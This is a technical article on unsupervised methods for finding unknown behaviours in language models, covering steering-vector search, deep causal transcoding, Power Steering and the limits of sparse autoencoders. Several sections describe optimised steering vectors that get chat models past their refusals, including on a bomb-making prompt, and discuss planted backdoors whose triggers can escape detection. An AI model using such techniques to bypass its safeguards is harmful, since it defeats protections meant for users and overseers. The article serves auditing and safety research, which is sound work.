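# Finding unknown behaviours in AI models without sparse autoencoders

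## What it means to find a problem nobody was looking for

The search for unknown behaviours in AI models is a branch of AI safety research that tries to discover what a model does, or would do in some situation, without starting from a description of the behaviour. Ordinary safety tests start with a description. Somebody worries that a model will help with a weapon or invent a citation, writes questions that would reveal it, and counts the bad answers. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), an account of research by fellows at that AI company, points out that tests people write cover only the risks they have already thought of.

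The best-known tool for finding unknown behaviours is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Without an SAE, researchers can search for small changes to a model's internal state that alter its behaviour, add random noise to that state, flag inputs on which it looks abnormal, or compare two models. It is easy to credit any of these methods with finding something its user already partly knew, so it matters what counts as a discovery.

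### Activations, steering and the word "unsupervised"

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them: the activation. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, every token position also has a running vector called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then

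$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_{\ell+1}(h_\ell),$$

where $f_{\ell+1}$ stands for whatever the next layer computes from this position and the earlier ones.

Because the layers only add to the stream, a researcher can add something too. A steering vector $\theta$ is a fixed vector added to the stream at one layer, so that $h_\ell$ becomes $h_\ell + \theta$ and the model then runs as usual. A well-chosen $\theta$ can make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The standard way to get such a vector is to collect prompts that show a behaviour and prompts that do not, and take the difference between their average activations, which requires knowing the behaviour in advance. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, removed this requirement by searching for vectors at an early layer that change the activations at a later layer as much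 as possible, whatever the change is.

Methods of this sort are called "unsupervised" because they use data without labels, but a researcher's hypothesis can still influence the search in other ways, such as through the choice of prompt. Mack and Turner trained 32 steering vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat, an open-weight chat model, using the single prompt "How can I make a bomb?" Most of the vectors only reworded the refusal, but two moved the answer into a fantasy game and two produced real-world instructions. The search had no labels directing it towards ways around a refusal. However, Mack and Turner had chosen a prompt that the model refuses, and a large change in behaviour on such a prompt is quite likely to be a change in whether the model refuses.

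Knowing about a behaviour in advance can also affect how a reader interprets a model's output. In a different experiment, the same researchers trained a small model to say it loved cheese whenever a certain pair of numbers appeared in an arithmetic question. One of their vectors made the model repeatedly declare its love for an unnamed product. They took this as a possible hint of the cheese behaviour, but a reader who didn't know about that behaviour would have had no reason to.

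A search may return hundreds of candidates, too many for anyone to read with equal care, so how they are sorted also matters. Ranking them by how harmful the outputs look to another language model in effect reintroduces a list of familiar harms.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single entry in an activation vector is hard to interpret because it usually responds to several unrelated concepts. The common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents many more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. SAEs are meant to separate these directions.

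Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ entries. The SAE computes $M$ feature values $f_i(x) \geq 0$, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and the $d_i$ are learned directions of length one, together called the dictionary. Training adjusts all of this to minimise, on average over a large body of text,

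$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x).$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each feature in use, so that only a few features are above zero on any one token. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest values. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) give the intuition for sparsity, which is that a whole dataset may span many concepts, while any one sentence contains very few.

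To learn what a feature stands for, a researcher gathers the passages where its value is highest and looks for what they have in common. There are too many features to do this by hand, so another language model usually writes the descriptions. Early SAEs, trained on a one-layer model, had features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers.

SAEs became the default tool for discovery because they can find a concept, such as Arabic text, without anyone asking for it. The older alternative is the linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation's entries and learns the weights from labelled examples, so it can find a concept only after someone has named it and collected the examples. An SAE returns a list of features without needing either step. In 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues described SAEs in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations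 with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* as an effective technique for discovering interpretable features without supervision.

### The suspected blind spot

What gets onto the list depends on the training text, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose some direction, at right angles to everything else in the dictionary, appears with strength $a$ in a fraction $p$ of the training tokens. If the dictionary has no entry for it, the loss on each of those tokens includes $a^2$ of reconstruction error. If it has one, the cheapest setting for the feature is $a - \lambda/2$ (assuming $a$ is larger than $\lambda/2$), and the cost comes down to $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. Averaged over all tokens, the entry therefore saves

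$$p\left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

A dictionary has a fixed number of entries, and training tends to use them for directions that reduce the loss a lot. An entry for a direction that is active once in a billion tokens barely reduces the loss, and an entry for one that is never active ($p = 0$) doesn't reduce it at all.

The worrying case is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has planted in a model so that it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger does not appear in the SAE's training text, the features behind the behaviour may never be active in that text. Mack and Turner gave this as a reason to look for directions by their effect on the model instead of by their use in reconstruction.

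Even a very large SAE can miss rare concepts. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) reports that one trained by Templeton and colleagues had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but lacked them for coffee shops and street intersections. Templeton's group estimated that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens might need a dictionary of a billion features. Instead of building a dictionary that large, Muhamed and colleagues took a general SAE and trained it further on text from one field. For physics, they started with about 9,200 tokens of papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens of similar text. The resulting dictionary covered markedly more of the field's rare words than one trained further on general text. But someone has to name the field first, which requires already knowing roughly where to look.

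Mack and Turner raise a counter-argument in a footnote. A model may track whether each input is a familiar kind of text. This feature would vary over ordinary data, so an SAE could learn it, and it might then activate strongly on a trigger absent from the SAE's training data. They thought this was plausible but not certain. The idea has some force because a model with a backdoor must check every input for the trigger, but a negative check may leave very little in the residual stream for an SAE to reconstruct.

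According to *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), SAE features are reused across concepts, so a concept that was absent from training can still activate some of them, but they may cover only part of it. On Imagenette, a small image-classification dataset, a linear classifier on the original representation reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, at most 1) of about 0.998. The best combinations of SAE features reached 0.897 with one SAE design and 0.752 with another. This comparison is rough because the classifier had a different amount of supervision, and it did not test backdoors in language models. There is good reason to suspect that SAEs have a blind spot for those backdoors, but these results do not establish it.

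### The dispute of 2025

Confidence in SAEs fell in 2025, mostly for a different reason. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which had released a large public set of SAEs called GemmaScope, tested whether SAEs beat simpler tools at a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open-weight models. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, some of which contained jailbreaks (wordings that get round a model's refusals) that the detectors had not seen.

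Detectors built on SAE features did worse than an ordinary linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected the SAE to help, because a detector that relies on a few clean concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training set. The linear probe, trained on the residual stream, scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A detector with only one SAE feature could not fit even the training data. One with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. When the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the score on unfamiliar prompts dropped by 0.048 with the original GemmaScope SAE, so the reconstruction had lost some information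 relevant to harmful intent.

The team decided to deprioritise fundamental research on SAEs, and its next directions included comparing models and studying deliberately deceptive ones. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where researchers can measure progress with proxy tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had also compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 classification tasks, and the SAEs did similarly poorly. Their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a recurring pattern in which an SAE looked promising, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers tried harder to find a strong baseline.

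It is unclear how much this bears on discovery. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who debated the results with the DeepMind side, thought the probing experiment tested the wrong thing, because even a perfect SAE might give probes that generalise no better than ordinary ones. The DeepMind side replied that the probing result was only one piece of evidence, alongside failed attempts at other tasks and a growing list of technical defects, and that such a wide gap still suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

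Peng and colleagues gave a fuller reply, pointing out that in the tasks where SAEs lost, the concept is an input. Someone specifies "harmful intent" or "basketball player", and the tool must detect it. An SAE's reconstruction contains strictly less information than the original activation, so we should expect a probe on the original to win. In the tasks where SAEs did well, the concept is an output. One group trained an SAE on news headlines, picked out the features that predicted how many readers engaged, and turned them into hypotheses. More of these reached statistical significance than hypotheses from topic models or from prompting a language model. Once a concept found this way has a name, anyone can catch a bad feature by labelling the data for that concept directly.

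The distinction seems right to us outsiders to the quarrel only up to a point.

Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it as the answer to the question. By this definition, a journalist who already knows what surprise is discovers an unknown concept on learning that surprise predicts clicks. This is a weaker standard than finding a behaviour in a model that nobody suspected. The result they cite that comes closest to a safety finding is an SAE's discovery that toxic responses often won in the human ratings developers use to train chatbots. Their paper mentions identifying undesirable behaviours in language models only as a proposed use. Their reply also does not remove the blind spot, since an SAE can only pick out concepts that are active in the passages someone runs through it.

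Even where SAEs are useful, other methods can work about as well. Smith and colleagues found their SAE useful for cleaning data. A feature for question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results when they looked for such accidental patterns using simple methods without an SAE.

Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data in which every true feature was known. In the conference version, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for around 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found every feature. Yet *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann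 and colleagues, 2026) calls SAEs an important tool for unsupervised concept discovery, and Anthropic has used a related dictionary method to compare released models.

### Four grades of discovery

Researchers say that a method "found" a behaviour in at least four different situations, and the evidence is worth very different amounts in each.

Grade one is confirming a known behaviour. Suppose customers complain that a travel company's chatbot agrees with everything they say. An engineer finds a direction in the residual stream that correlates with agreeing, and shows that the chatbot argues back once she subtracts it. She has learned where the model represents the behaviour, but she already knew from the complaints that it existed.

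Grade two is open recovery, in which the tester plants a behaviour in a model and knows what it is while looking for it. A model built to carry a planted behaviour is called a model organism. Suppose a researcher trains a chatbot to recommend one hotel chain whenever a user mentions a wedding. He runs a steering search, collects 200 altered versions of the chatbot, searches their outputs for the chain's name, and finds it in three versions. The search can evidently reach the behaviour, but a reader who didn't know the name might not have noticed those three. The researcher could also have kept adjusting the settings until the name appeared. The cheese experiment belongs to this grade, and Mack and Turner tuned its settings by hand.

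Grade three is blind recovery. The researcher gives the same chatbot to another team and tells them only that something may be wrong with it. They have a week to commit to a written answer before the researcher reveals the correct one. The answer must be specific, such as "It pushes one hotel chain on people planning weddings"; "It is rather commercial" is too vague to count. The test is better if some of the chatbots in the batch have nothing planted in them, because it then also reveals false alarms. Even so, the team has been told to look for a problem, and a person planted the one they are looking for, perhaps in a way that makes it easier to find than a flaw that arose by accident.

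Grade four is the discovery of an unsought problem, meaning an unwanted behaviour that nobody had specified before a method or an observer revealed it. Suppose an airline is about to replace its chatbot. A comparison of the old and new models flags a few dozen differences, and someone who follows up one of them finds that the new chatbot tells customers who write in Polish that they have no right to a refund. Engineers get the same answer when they type ordinary Polish questions into the unaltered new chatbot, and so does an outside group working only from the written description.

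Marks guessed that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from grade four, finding issues that nobody anticipated. He put more weight on overseeing what a model is doing in cases where no available data isolates the flaw. Still, people who talk about finding unknown unknowns are promising grade four, and a claim to have reached it should meet some conditions.

A finding counts as a problem nobody was looking for only if it meets four conditions. First, the model must have been built for use, with nothing planted in it. Second, nobody may have specified the behaviour in advance, including through the choice of prompts or the ranking rule. If researchers search with bomb-making prompts and find a way around refusals, they have found roughly what they were looking for. Third, the behaviour must occur in the unaltered model, on inputs that a user might plausibly send.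 Steering can produce behaviour that no user would ever meet. For example, one of Mack and Turner's vectors made Qwen treat "How can I tame a wolf?" as a question about the video game Minecraft, which is not a defect in the unaltered model. Fourth, someone other than the finders must reproduce the behaviour.

All of that establishes that the problem is real, but crediting the method requires a fair comparison with simply reading outputs. In that comparison, a competent person, or a language model set to question the target, gets the same number of hours and the same computing budget. They aren't told what the method found, because almost any behaviour is easy to elicit once someone has described it. If they find the problem too, the discovery stands but the method was unnecessary. Simple baselines have done well before. Marks mentions that plain semantic search held up against SAE-based techniques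 in an exercise where teams looked for a model's hidden flaw.

The effort counted for a method should include the time people spend checking candidates that lead nowhere. Anthropic acknowledges that a single comparison of two models can surface thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may correspond to meaningful risks. If only one of five thousand candidates is a real problem, the user still has most of the searching to do, and could have read many ordinary conversations in the same time.

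## The mathematics of searching for steering vectors without labels

Searching for a behaviour without describing it requires some other quantity to maximise. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner maximise the size of the change that a vector causes later in the network. They start from a rough picture of how a transformer writes, in which early layers extract the meaning of the text, middle layers form something like a plan, and the final layers turn the plan into words. If that picture is right, a vector that is added at an early layer and greatly changes the middle layers should lead the model to a different plan.

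### The objective

The researcher picks a source layer $s$, where the vector goes in, a later target layer $t$, where she measures its effect, and one or more prompts. She runs the model on each prompt without interference and stores the activations at the target layer. Then she adds a vector $\theta$ to the stream at the source layer, runs the model again and compares. Write $h_{i,j}(\theta)$ for the target-layer activation on prompt $i$ at token $j$. The search solves

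$$\max_{\|\theta\|_2 = R}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{j\in I_i}\big\|h_{i,j}(\theta)-h_{i,j}(0)\big\|_2^{\,p}\Big)^{1/q},$$

where $I_i$ is the set of token positions that count for prompt $i$, and $R$ is a length that the researcher fixes in advance. Without that limit, the search could go on lengthening $\theta$ until the model wrote gibberish. Raising $p$ makes large changes count for more relative to small ones, and Mack and Turner use $q$ to control how far the change concentrates on a few token positions. In the simplest case, $p = 2$ and $q = 1$, the whole expression is the total squared change in the target activations.

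An optimiser begins with a random $\theta$ of length $R$ and keeps moving it in whatever direction increases the objective, holding the length constant. It stops when no small move increases the objective further. There are usually many stopping points, so Mack and Turner restart from different random vectors, in the hope that different stopping points correspond to different behaviours. They can also require each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones, which they found useful with larger models. Finally, they read the text the model generates with each vector in place.

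A fixed vector adds the same values to the activations for every input. Mack and Turner also trained adapters, small changes to a weight matrix at the source layer, whose effect varies with the activations. *unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* reports a search that starts from adapters and then checks which of them a single vector could replace. The search used 20 adapters on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a loss based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of next-word probabilities is from another. Only five of the 20 corresponded to a vector with an interpretable effect. Twenty adapters on one model is a small sample, but a search confined to fixed vectors may well miss changes that a slightly more flexible search would find.

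### Why a large effect might mean something

For most of the examples Mack and Turner tried, there was a "Goldilocks" vector length at which the model wrote fluent text that differed from its usual answer. They had worried that no such length would exist, because a short vector would do nothing and a long one would produce nonsense. They had the impression that random vectors have no Goldilocks length. A random vector as long as a successful one typically changes nothing or only rewords the usual answer.

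They explain this by noise stability, the tendency of deep networks to damp random disturbances from layer to layer. Later layers respond strongly to only some directions in the stream, and a random vector lies mostly in directions that have little effect. A vector whose downstream effect is abnormally large for its length must therefore lie along directions that later computations use, even if those directions are never active on ordinary text.

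A small calculation shows how easily random vectors miss. Suppose the stream has 4,096 entries, and the network multiplies a push along one special direction by 20 and a push along any other direction by 1. On average, only 1/4,096 of a random unit vector's squared length lies along the special direction, so its expected squared effect is

$$\frac{20^2 + 4095}{4096} \approx 1.1.$$

That is an effect of about 1.05, compared with 20 for the special direction. Somebody trying random vectors would almost certainly never notice the special direction, but an optimiser would move towards it.

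Strong amplification doesn't show that a direction is meaningful, because every network has some direction that it amplifies most, even a network with random weights. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) argues that depth alone spreads a network's amplification factors apart, under conditions compatible with random initialisation. Depth therefore probably explains some of the gap between the best vector and a random one, although the argument concerns piecewise-linear networks and a transformer may behave differently. Fluent output from the steered model and the same effect on prompts not used in the search are better evidence that a vector matters.

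### An example with two numbers

Suppose the source layer holds only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, both zero when nobody interferes, and the later layers turn them into

$$f(a,b) = (3a,\ 0.5b + 2b^2).$$

The size of the effect depends on the direction of the push and on its length:

| Length $R$ | Push along $a$ | Push along $b$ | Push along $-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

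The strongest direction is $a$ at $R = 0.5$, but $b$ overtakes it once $R$ passes 1.25 and is the strongest at $R = 2$. The sign also matters, since reversing a push of length 2 along $b$ lowers its effect from 9 to 7. If $a$ controls the layout of an answer and $b$ controls some hidden behaviour, a researcher who searches only at $R = 0.5$ will conclude that layout is the main thing the model can change.

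The example also shows why restarts are necessary. At $R = 2$, an ascent that starts with $b$ anywhere between −1.25 and 0.875 ends at a pure push along $a$ with an effect of 6, although an effect of 9 is available along $b$.

A linear method measures only how the output responds to very small pushes. The $b^2$ term then vanishes, leaving a rate of 3 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$. The method therefore scores $a$ six times higher than $b$ at every length, and treats $b$ and $-b$ as the same direction.

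### Deep causal transcoding

Later in 2024 Mack and Turner put the search on a firmer footing with a framework called deep causal transcoding. Let $\Delta(\theta)$ be the change in the target activations that $\theta$ causes, averaged over prompts and token positions. Their proposal is that, for a vector of length $R$ pointing in the unit direction $\theta$, a short sum approximates the effect of the whole stack of layers in between:

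$$\Delta(R\theta) \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \alpha_\ell\, \sigma(v_\ell \cdot \theta)\, u_\ell.$$

In each term, the dot product $v_\ell \cdot \theta$ measures how far the push $\theta$ lies along an input direction $v_\ell$. The function $\sigma$ converts that number into a response, which moves the target activations along an output direction $u_\ell$ with strength $\alpha_\ell$. The sum of these terms is a neural network with one hidden layer, used in place of about ten layers of a transformer. The input directions serve as steering vectors.

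Mack and Turner illustrate the idea with refusal. One component writes a signal to the stream that the user is asking for something harmful, and a later component reads it and writes a signal to refuse. They suggest that many behaviours of interest depend on circuits this short, and that the effects of such circuits persist across layers while those of less important calculations fade. A backdoor might work the same way, with a signal that the trigger is present as the input and the planted behaviour as the output. The sum describes a behaviour badly if it takes a longer chain of steps.

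Fitting the sum to the effects of random vectors would be slow, because in thousands of dimensions a random vector is nearly at right angles to every $v_\ell$ and reveals little about any of them. Mack and Turner instead match the derivatives of $\Delta$ at zero. Let $T^{(k)}$ be the array of its $k$-th derivatives and $\hat T^{(k)}$ the corresponding array for the approximation. They minimise

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k!}\,\big\|R^k T^{(k)} - \hat T^{(k)}\big\|^2.$$

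The choice of $\sigma$ decides which derivatives can influence the answer.

**Linear, $\sigma(x) = x$.** Only the first derivatives matter. They form the Jacobian $J$, the matrix that says how small changes at the source layer alter the activations at the target layer. The singular value decomposition, a standard piece of linear algebra, writes it as

$$J = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, u_\ell v_\ell^{\top},$$

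where the input directions $v_\ell$ (the right singular vectors) are at right angles to one another, as are the output directions, and the singular values $\alpha_\ell$ say how much the network amplifies each input direction. The calculation is easy, but it returns perpendicular directions whether or not the model's own features are perpendicular.

Suppose a model has two equally strong features with input directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and perpendicular outputs. The strongest singular vector is then about $(0.89, 0.45)$, exactly halfway between the two features, and the other is about $(0.45, -0.89)$, along their difference. Neither vector is a feature of the model, which is a serious problem if models store concepts in superposition, because the features then cannot all be perpendicular.

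**Quadratic, $\sigma(x) = x^2$.** Here only the second derivatives matter. They form the Hessian, a three-way array whose entry $T^{(2)}_{ijk}$ says how output $i$ responds to inputs $j$ and $k$ together. The task is to write this array as a sum of products,

$$T^{(2)}_{ijk} \approx \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, u_{\ell,i}\, v_{\ell,j}\, v_{\ell,k}.$$

A matrix can be split into non-perpendicular pieces in many ways, so the matrix alone doesn't identify the true ones. A three-way array allows fewer splits, and algorithms can provably recover its pieces when no two features are too similar. In theory, one algorithm recovers on the order of $d^{1.5}$ random features in a stream of $d$ entries, or roughly 260,000 for $d = 4{,}096$. But its running time grows as about $d^{6}$, which makes it too slow to use in practice. Mack and Turner used an algorithm that takes less compute, but its guarantee covers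 far fewer than $d$ features.

In the two-number example, the quadratic version would detect $b$ but miss $a$, because the second derivative of the response to $a$ is zero. It also couldn't distinguish $b$ from $-b$.

**Exponential, $\sigma(x) = e^x - 1$.** Every derivative of this function at zero equals 1, so a single set of directions has to fit the derivatives of all orders at once. As long as $R$ is small enough for the Taylor series of $\Delta$ to converge, minimising $L$ is the same as maximising

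$$\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, u_\ell \cdot \Delta(Rv_\ell)\ -\ \frac12 \sum_{\ell,\ell'} \alpha_\ell \alpha_{\ell'}\,(u_\ell \cdot u_{\ell'})\big(e^{v_\ell \cdot v_{\ell'}} - 1\big).$$

The left-hand sum rewards vectors that have a large effect. For a single vector, the best $u$ points along $\Delta(Rv)$, and the reward is then the size of the disturbance, which is essentially the original objective. The right-hand sum penalises pairs that resemble each other in both input and output directions.

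Mack and Turner maximise this with a procedure they call orthogonalised gradient iteration. It starts from an approximate linear solution and repeats a short loop:

1. Replace the current input directions with a perpendicular set that spans the same space, to stop them all collapsing onto the strongest one.
2. Set each output direction $u_\ell$ to the actual effect $\Delta(Rv_\ell)$.
3. Set each input direction $v_\ell$ to the direction in which a small change would most increase the effect along the old $u_\ell$.
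4. Rescale everything to length one.

Each pass completely replaces the old directions, so the final vectors are not necessarily perpendicular. Solving a system of linear equations after the last pass gives the strengths $\alpha_\ell$. With 512 vectors, the method converges in about ten passes, which take around 30 seconds on one H100 data-centre GPU for a model with seven billion parameters. There is no proof that the method recovers the true features.

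To compare the versions, Mack and Turner looked for vectors that stop Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat from refusing. They trained 512 vectors between layers 10 and 20 on up to 16 harmful instructions, picked the best one using 32 instructions, and tested it on another 100. They scored each version by how much the model preferred "Sure" to "Sorry" as the next word, measured in logits. The exponential version did best, but the quadratic version and a linear version that used only 32 random combinations of the target activations also scored around 8. The exact Jacobian scored about −6, so the model still preferred "Sorry". Mack and Turner see this failure as a sign that the model's features are not perpendicular.

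The experiment is good evidence about which algorithm finds stronger directions, but weaker evidence about discovering unknown behaviours, because the prompts and the ranking both targeted refusal.

### Choosing the length

The exponential version needs a value for $R$. If $R$ is very small, the Jacobian dominates the loss and the problem of perpendicular features returns. If it is very large, the high-order derivatives dominate, and these are probably mostly noise. Mack and Turner look for a length at which the network has begun to depart from linear behaviour. They draw random unit directions $v$, compare the actual effect of each with the effect the Jacobian predicts, and add up the squared differences:

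$$E(R) = \sum_{v} \big\|\Delta(Rv) - R\,Jv\big\|^2.$$

They then solve for the $R$ at which $E(R)$ equals a fixed number $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 0.5$ worked for various models, mostly with around seven billion parameters, when the source and target were ten layers apart. They use the same $R$ to find vectors and to steer with them.

The procedure uses one length for every direction, so it assumes that all the important features start to respond non-linearly at about the same scale. In the two-number example, a search at $R = 1$ would still rank $a$ first. The use of random directions is also hard to reconcile with the argument from noise stability. If random vectors mostly miss the directions the model is sensitive to, they show the length at which a typical direction becomes non-linear, and a rare direction may do so at a different length.

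### Power Steering

The exact Jacobian did badly in that comparison, but analysing it takes little compute. Ayyub and Strand used it to build a method called Power Steering (*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, 2026), which finds the Jacobian's right singular vectors by power iteration, without forming the full matrix.

Power iteration starts with a random vector $v$, computes $J^{\top}Jv$, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. To see why this works, write the starting vector as a sum of the singular vectors, $v = \sum_i c_i v_i$. Each round multiplies the $i$-th part by $\alpha_i^2$, so after $k$ rounds the vector is proportional to

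$$\sum_i c_i\, \alpha_i^{2k}\, v_i.$$

The part with the largest singular value soon becomes much larger than the others. In the two-number example, the singular values are 3 and 0.5, so each round shrinks $b$ relative to $a$ by a factor of 36. The method needs only products with $J$ and $J^{\top}$, which the software that trains neural networks can already compute.

To get several vectors at once, Ayyub and Strand use block power iteration. They start with a set of random perpendicular vectors, apply the same step to each, and make the set perpendicular again after every round. A final rotation separates the individual singular vectors within the space the set has converged to. On the models they tested, this took at most five rounds, or about 15 passes through the model for each pair of layers.

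Power Steering is closely related to the loop in the exponential transcoder. When $R$ is tiny, $\Delta(Rv)$ is almost exactly $RJv$, and setting $u$ to $Jv$ and then $v$ to $J^{\top}u$ is a step of power iteration. However, the exponential transcoder measures effects at a distance $R$ from the model's normal state, where terms like $b^2$ also contribute, while Power Steering measures them at the normal state.

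Because the method takes little compute, a researcher can examine every pair of layers instead of guessing which to use. For Qwen3-8B and a single prompt asking for a phishing email, Ayyub and Strand computed 12 vectors per pair in about 30 minutes on a machine with eight A100 chips. For each vector they measured the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-word probabilities, and they generated text only for layer pairs where at least one vector's divergence exceeded 0.5. This filter was useful but noisy, because a high value sometimes reflected only a change of formatting, or one nonsensical token followed by the usual answer. The vector with the largest singular value did not always shift the probabilities most.

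Scale and sign both caused difficulties, as expected from the two-number example. The first experiments used a fixed steering length of 10, although the typical size of a layer's output varied about fiftyfold across the model. Vectors from early layers produced incoherent text, and those from late layers seemed weak. Setting the length to 0.35 times the size of the residual stream at each layer largely fixed both problems. Singular vectors also have no preferred sign, and the map covered only one sign of each, so it may have missed behaviours in the opposite direction. Beyond roughly the top five, the singular values were nearly equal, which makes the individual vectors unreliable, but some of those vectors still changed the model's behaviour.

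Ayyub and Strand compared their method with the 2024 search on seven evaluations. The two had similar effects on the model's preference between answers, and the 2024 search did modestly better on the text the model wrote. Both steered the model more strongly than the standard method, which uses labelled examples.

This is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. The exact Jacobian had scored poorly on refusal, and Mack had also tried what amounted to its top few singular vectors on a small Qwen model with a bomb-making prompt, where they did nothing interesting at any length. Ayyub and Strand used newer models, and in one comparison on Qwen3-14B they picked the best of 12 vectors by how much each shifted the answers under study. Either difference might explain the disagreement. Running the exact Jacobian, the original search and the exponential transcoder on one model, with the same layers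 and vector lengths, would do much to resolve it.

### Large effects and important ones

All these methods rank directions by how much they change the model's activations, which doesn't measure how much the change matters. A direction that switches an answer from English prose to Python code changes nearly all the downstream activations. One that changes "you are entitled to a refund" to "you are not entitled to a refund" may change them very little, even though a customer would want to know about it, so subtle faults seem especially likely to rank low.

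*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* points out that searching without labels may turn up behaviours nobody would have thought to look for, but doesn't guarantee finding any particular one. An empty result is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. If 500 vectors produce nothing alarming, the model may be safe, or its worst behaviour may have a small effect at the layers, vector length and prompt the auditor chose.

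The prompt probably has the most influence. Ayyub and Strand found steering easiest on prompts where two behaviours compete, such as complying and refusing. On stories and coding tasks they mostly got changes in style and format, with an occasional surprise, such as a low-ranked vector that made Qwen3-8B refuse to write a letter in the character of a Victorian lighthouse keeper.

### Many vectors for one behaviour

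Requiring vectors to be perpendicular is supposed to make them produce different behaviours. In *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (2024), Goldman-Wetzler and Turner tested how far this holds. They took a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python and trained new vectors to produce the same average activations at layer 16, each perpendicular to all the previous ones. The model's stream has 2,048 entries, so at most 2,048 vectors can be perpendicular to one another. More than 800 of them made the model write code, for instance by answering a question about bombs with the definition of a `Bomb` class. Later vectors mostly produced compliance or refusal, and after 1,558 the rest shrank towards zero.

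Averaging the first 20 of these vectors removed their shared effect, and the model refused as usual. The vectors are therefore not simply noisy copies of one direction. If the layers between were linear, the average would have kept the effect exactly, because the average of 20 identical outputs is the same output. A natural explanation is that the behaviour has a threshold and the average is too short to reach it, since averaging 20 perpendicular vectors of equal length gives a vector about 4.5 times shorter. In line with this, the new vectors had to be much longer than the original, which had length 7. The ones that Goldman-Wetzler and Turner shortened to that length stopped working.

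Mack and Turner found something similar for refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model. Of 512 vectors from an exponential transcoder, 240 passed their threshold for overcoming refusal. The average cosine similarity between these vectors was 0.36 in absolute value, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction, up to sign. Adding the average of these 240 vectors to the stream scored 9.8 on the "Sure" against "Sorry" scale, above the mean of 7.85 for individual vectors but well below the best single vector at 14.19.

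Removing directions from the model gave the opposite pattern, with the average direction working better (7.3) than even the best individual one (5.94). Removing a typical individual direction failed (−2.39 on average). Mack and Turner suggest that the model has one primary direction, which it normally uses to recognise harmful requests, and many secondary ones that change its behaviour only when someone steers along them.

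The number of vectors a search returns is a poor measure of how many behaviours it has found. A list of 500 could contain 240 versions of one behaviour, and a person would have to read much of the list to notice. The penalty in the exponential objective doesn't prevent this, because the term $e^{v_\ell \cdot v_{\ell'}} - 1$ is zero for two perpendicular input directions, even if their effects are identical.

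A search could instead require the effects to differ, by training a set of vectors together and maximising the distances between the target activations they produce. Each vector might then produce a different kind of gibberish, so the search would also need a term that keeps the model fairly close to its normal state under every vector.

### Activations that no input produces

Another possibility is that Goldman-Wetzler and Turner's long vectors work by forcing the model into a state it would never otherwise enter. Nothing in the objective keeps the steered activations near those that real text produces. A vector may therefore show how the network could work when steered but nothing about how it works otherwise.

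Two findings suggest that this explanation is incomplete for the code vectors. The vectors also work on other prompts, and when Goldman-Wetzler and Turner repeated the exercise for vectors that made the model answer as an alien species or set a science problem, they found far fewer close equivalents. If the optimiser were just finding arbitrary weak points, it is unclear why writing code should have so many more of them. One explanation is that a common feature needs several representations so that it can combine with many others, but Goldman-Wetzler and Turner doubt that this would take 800.

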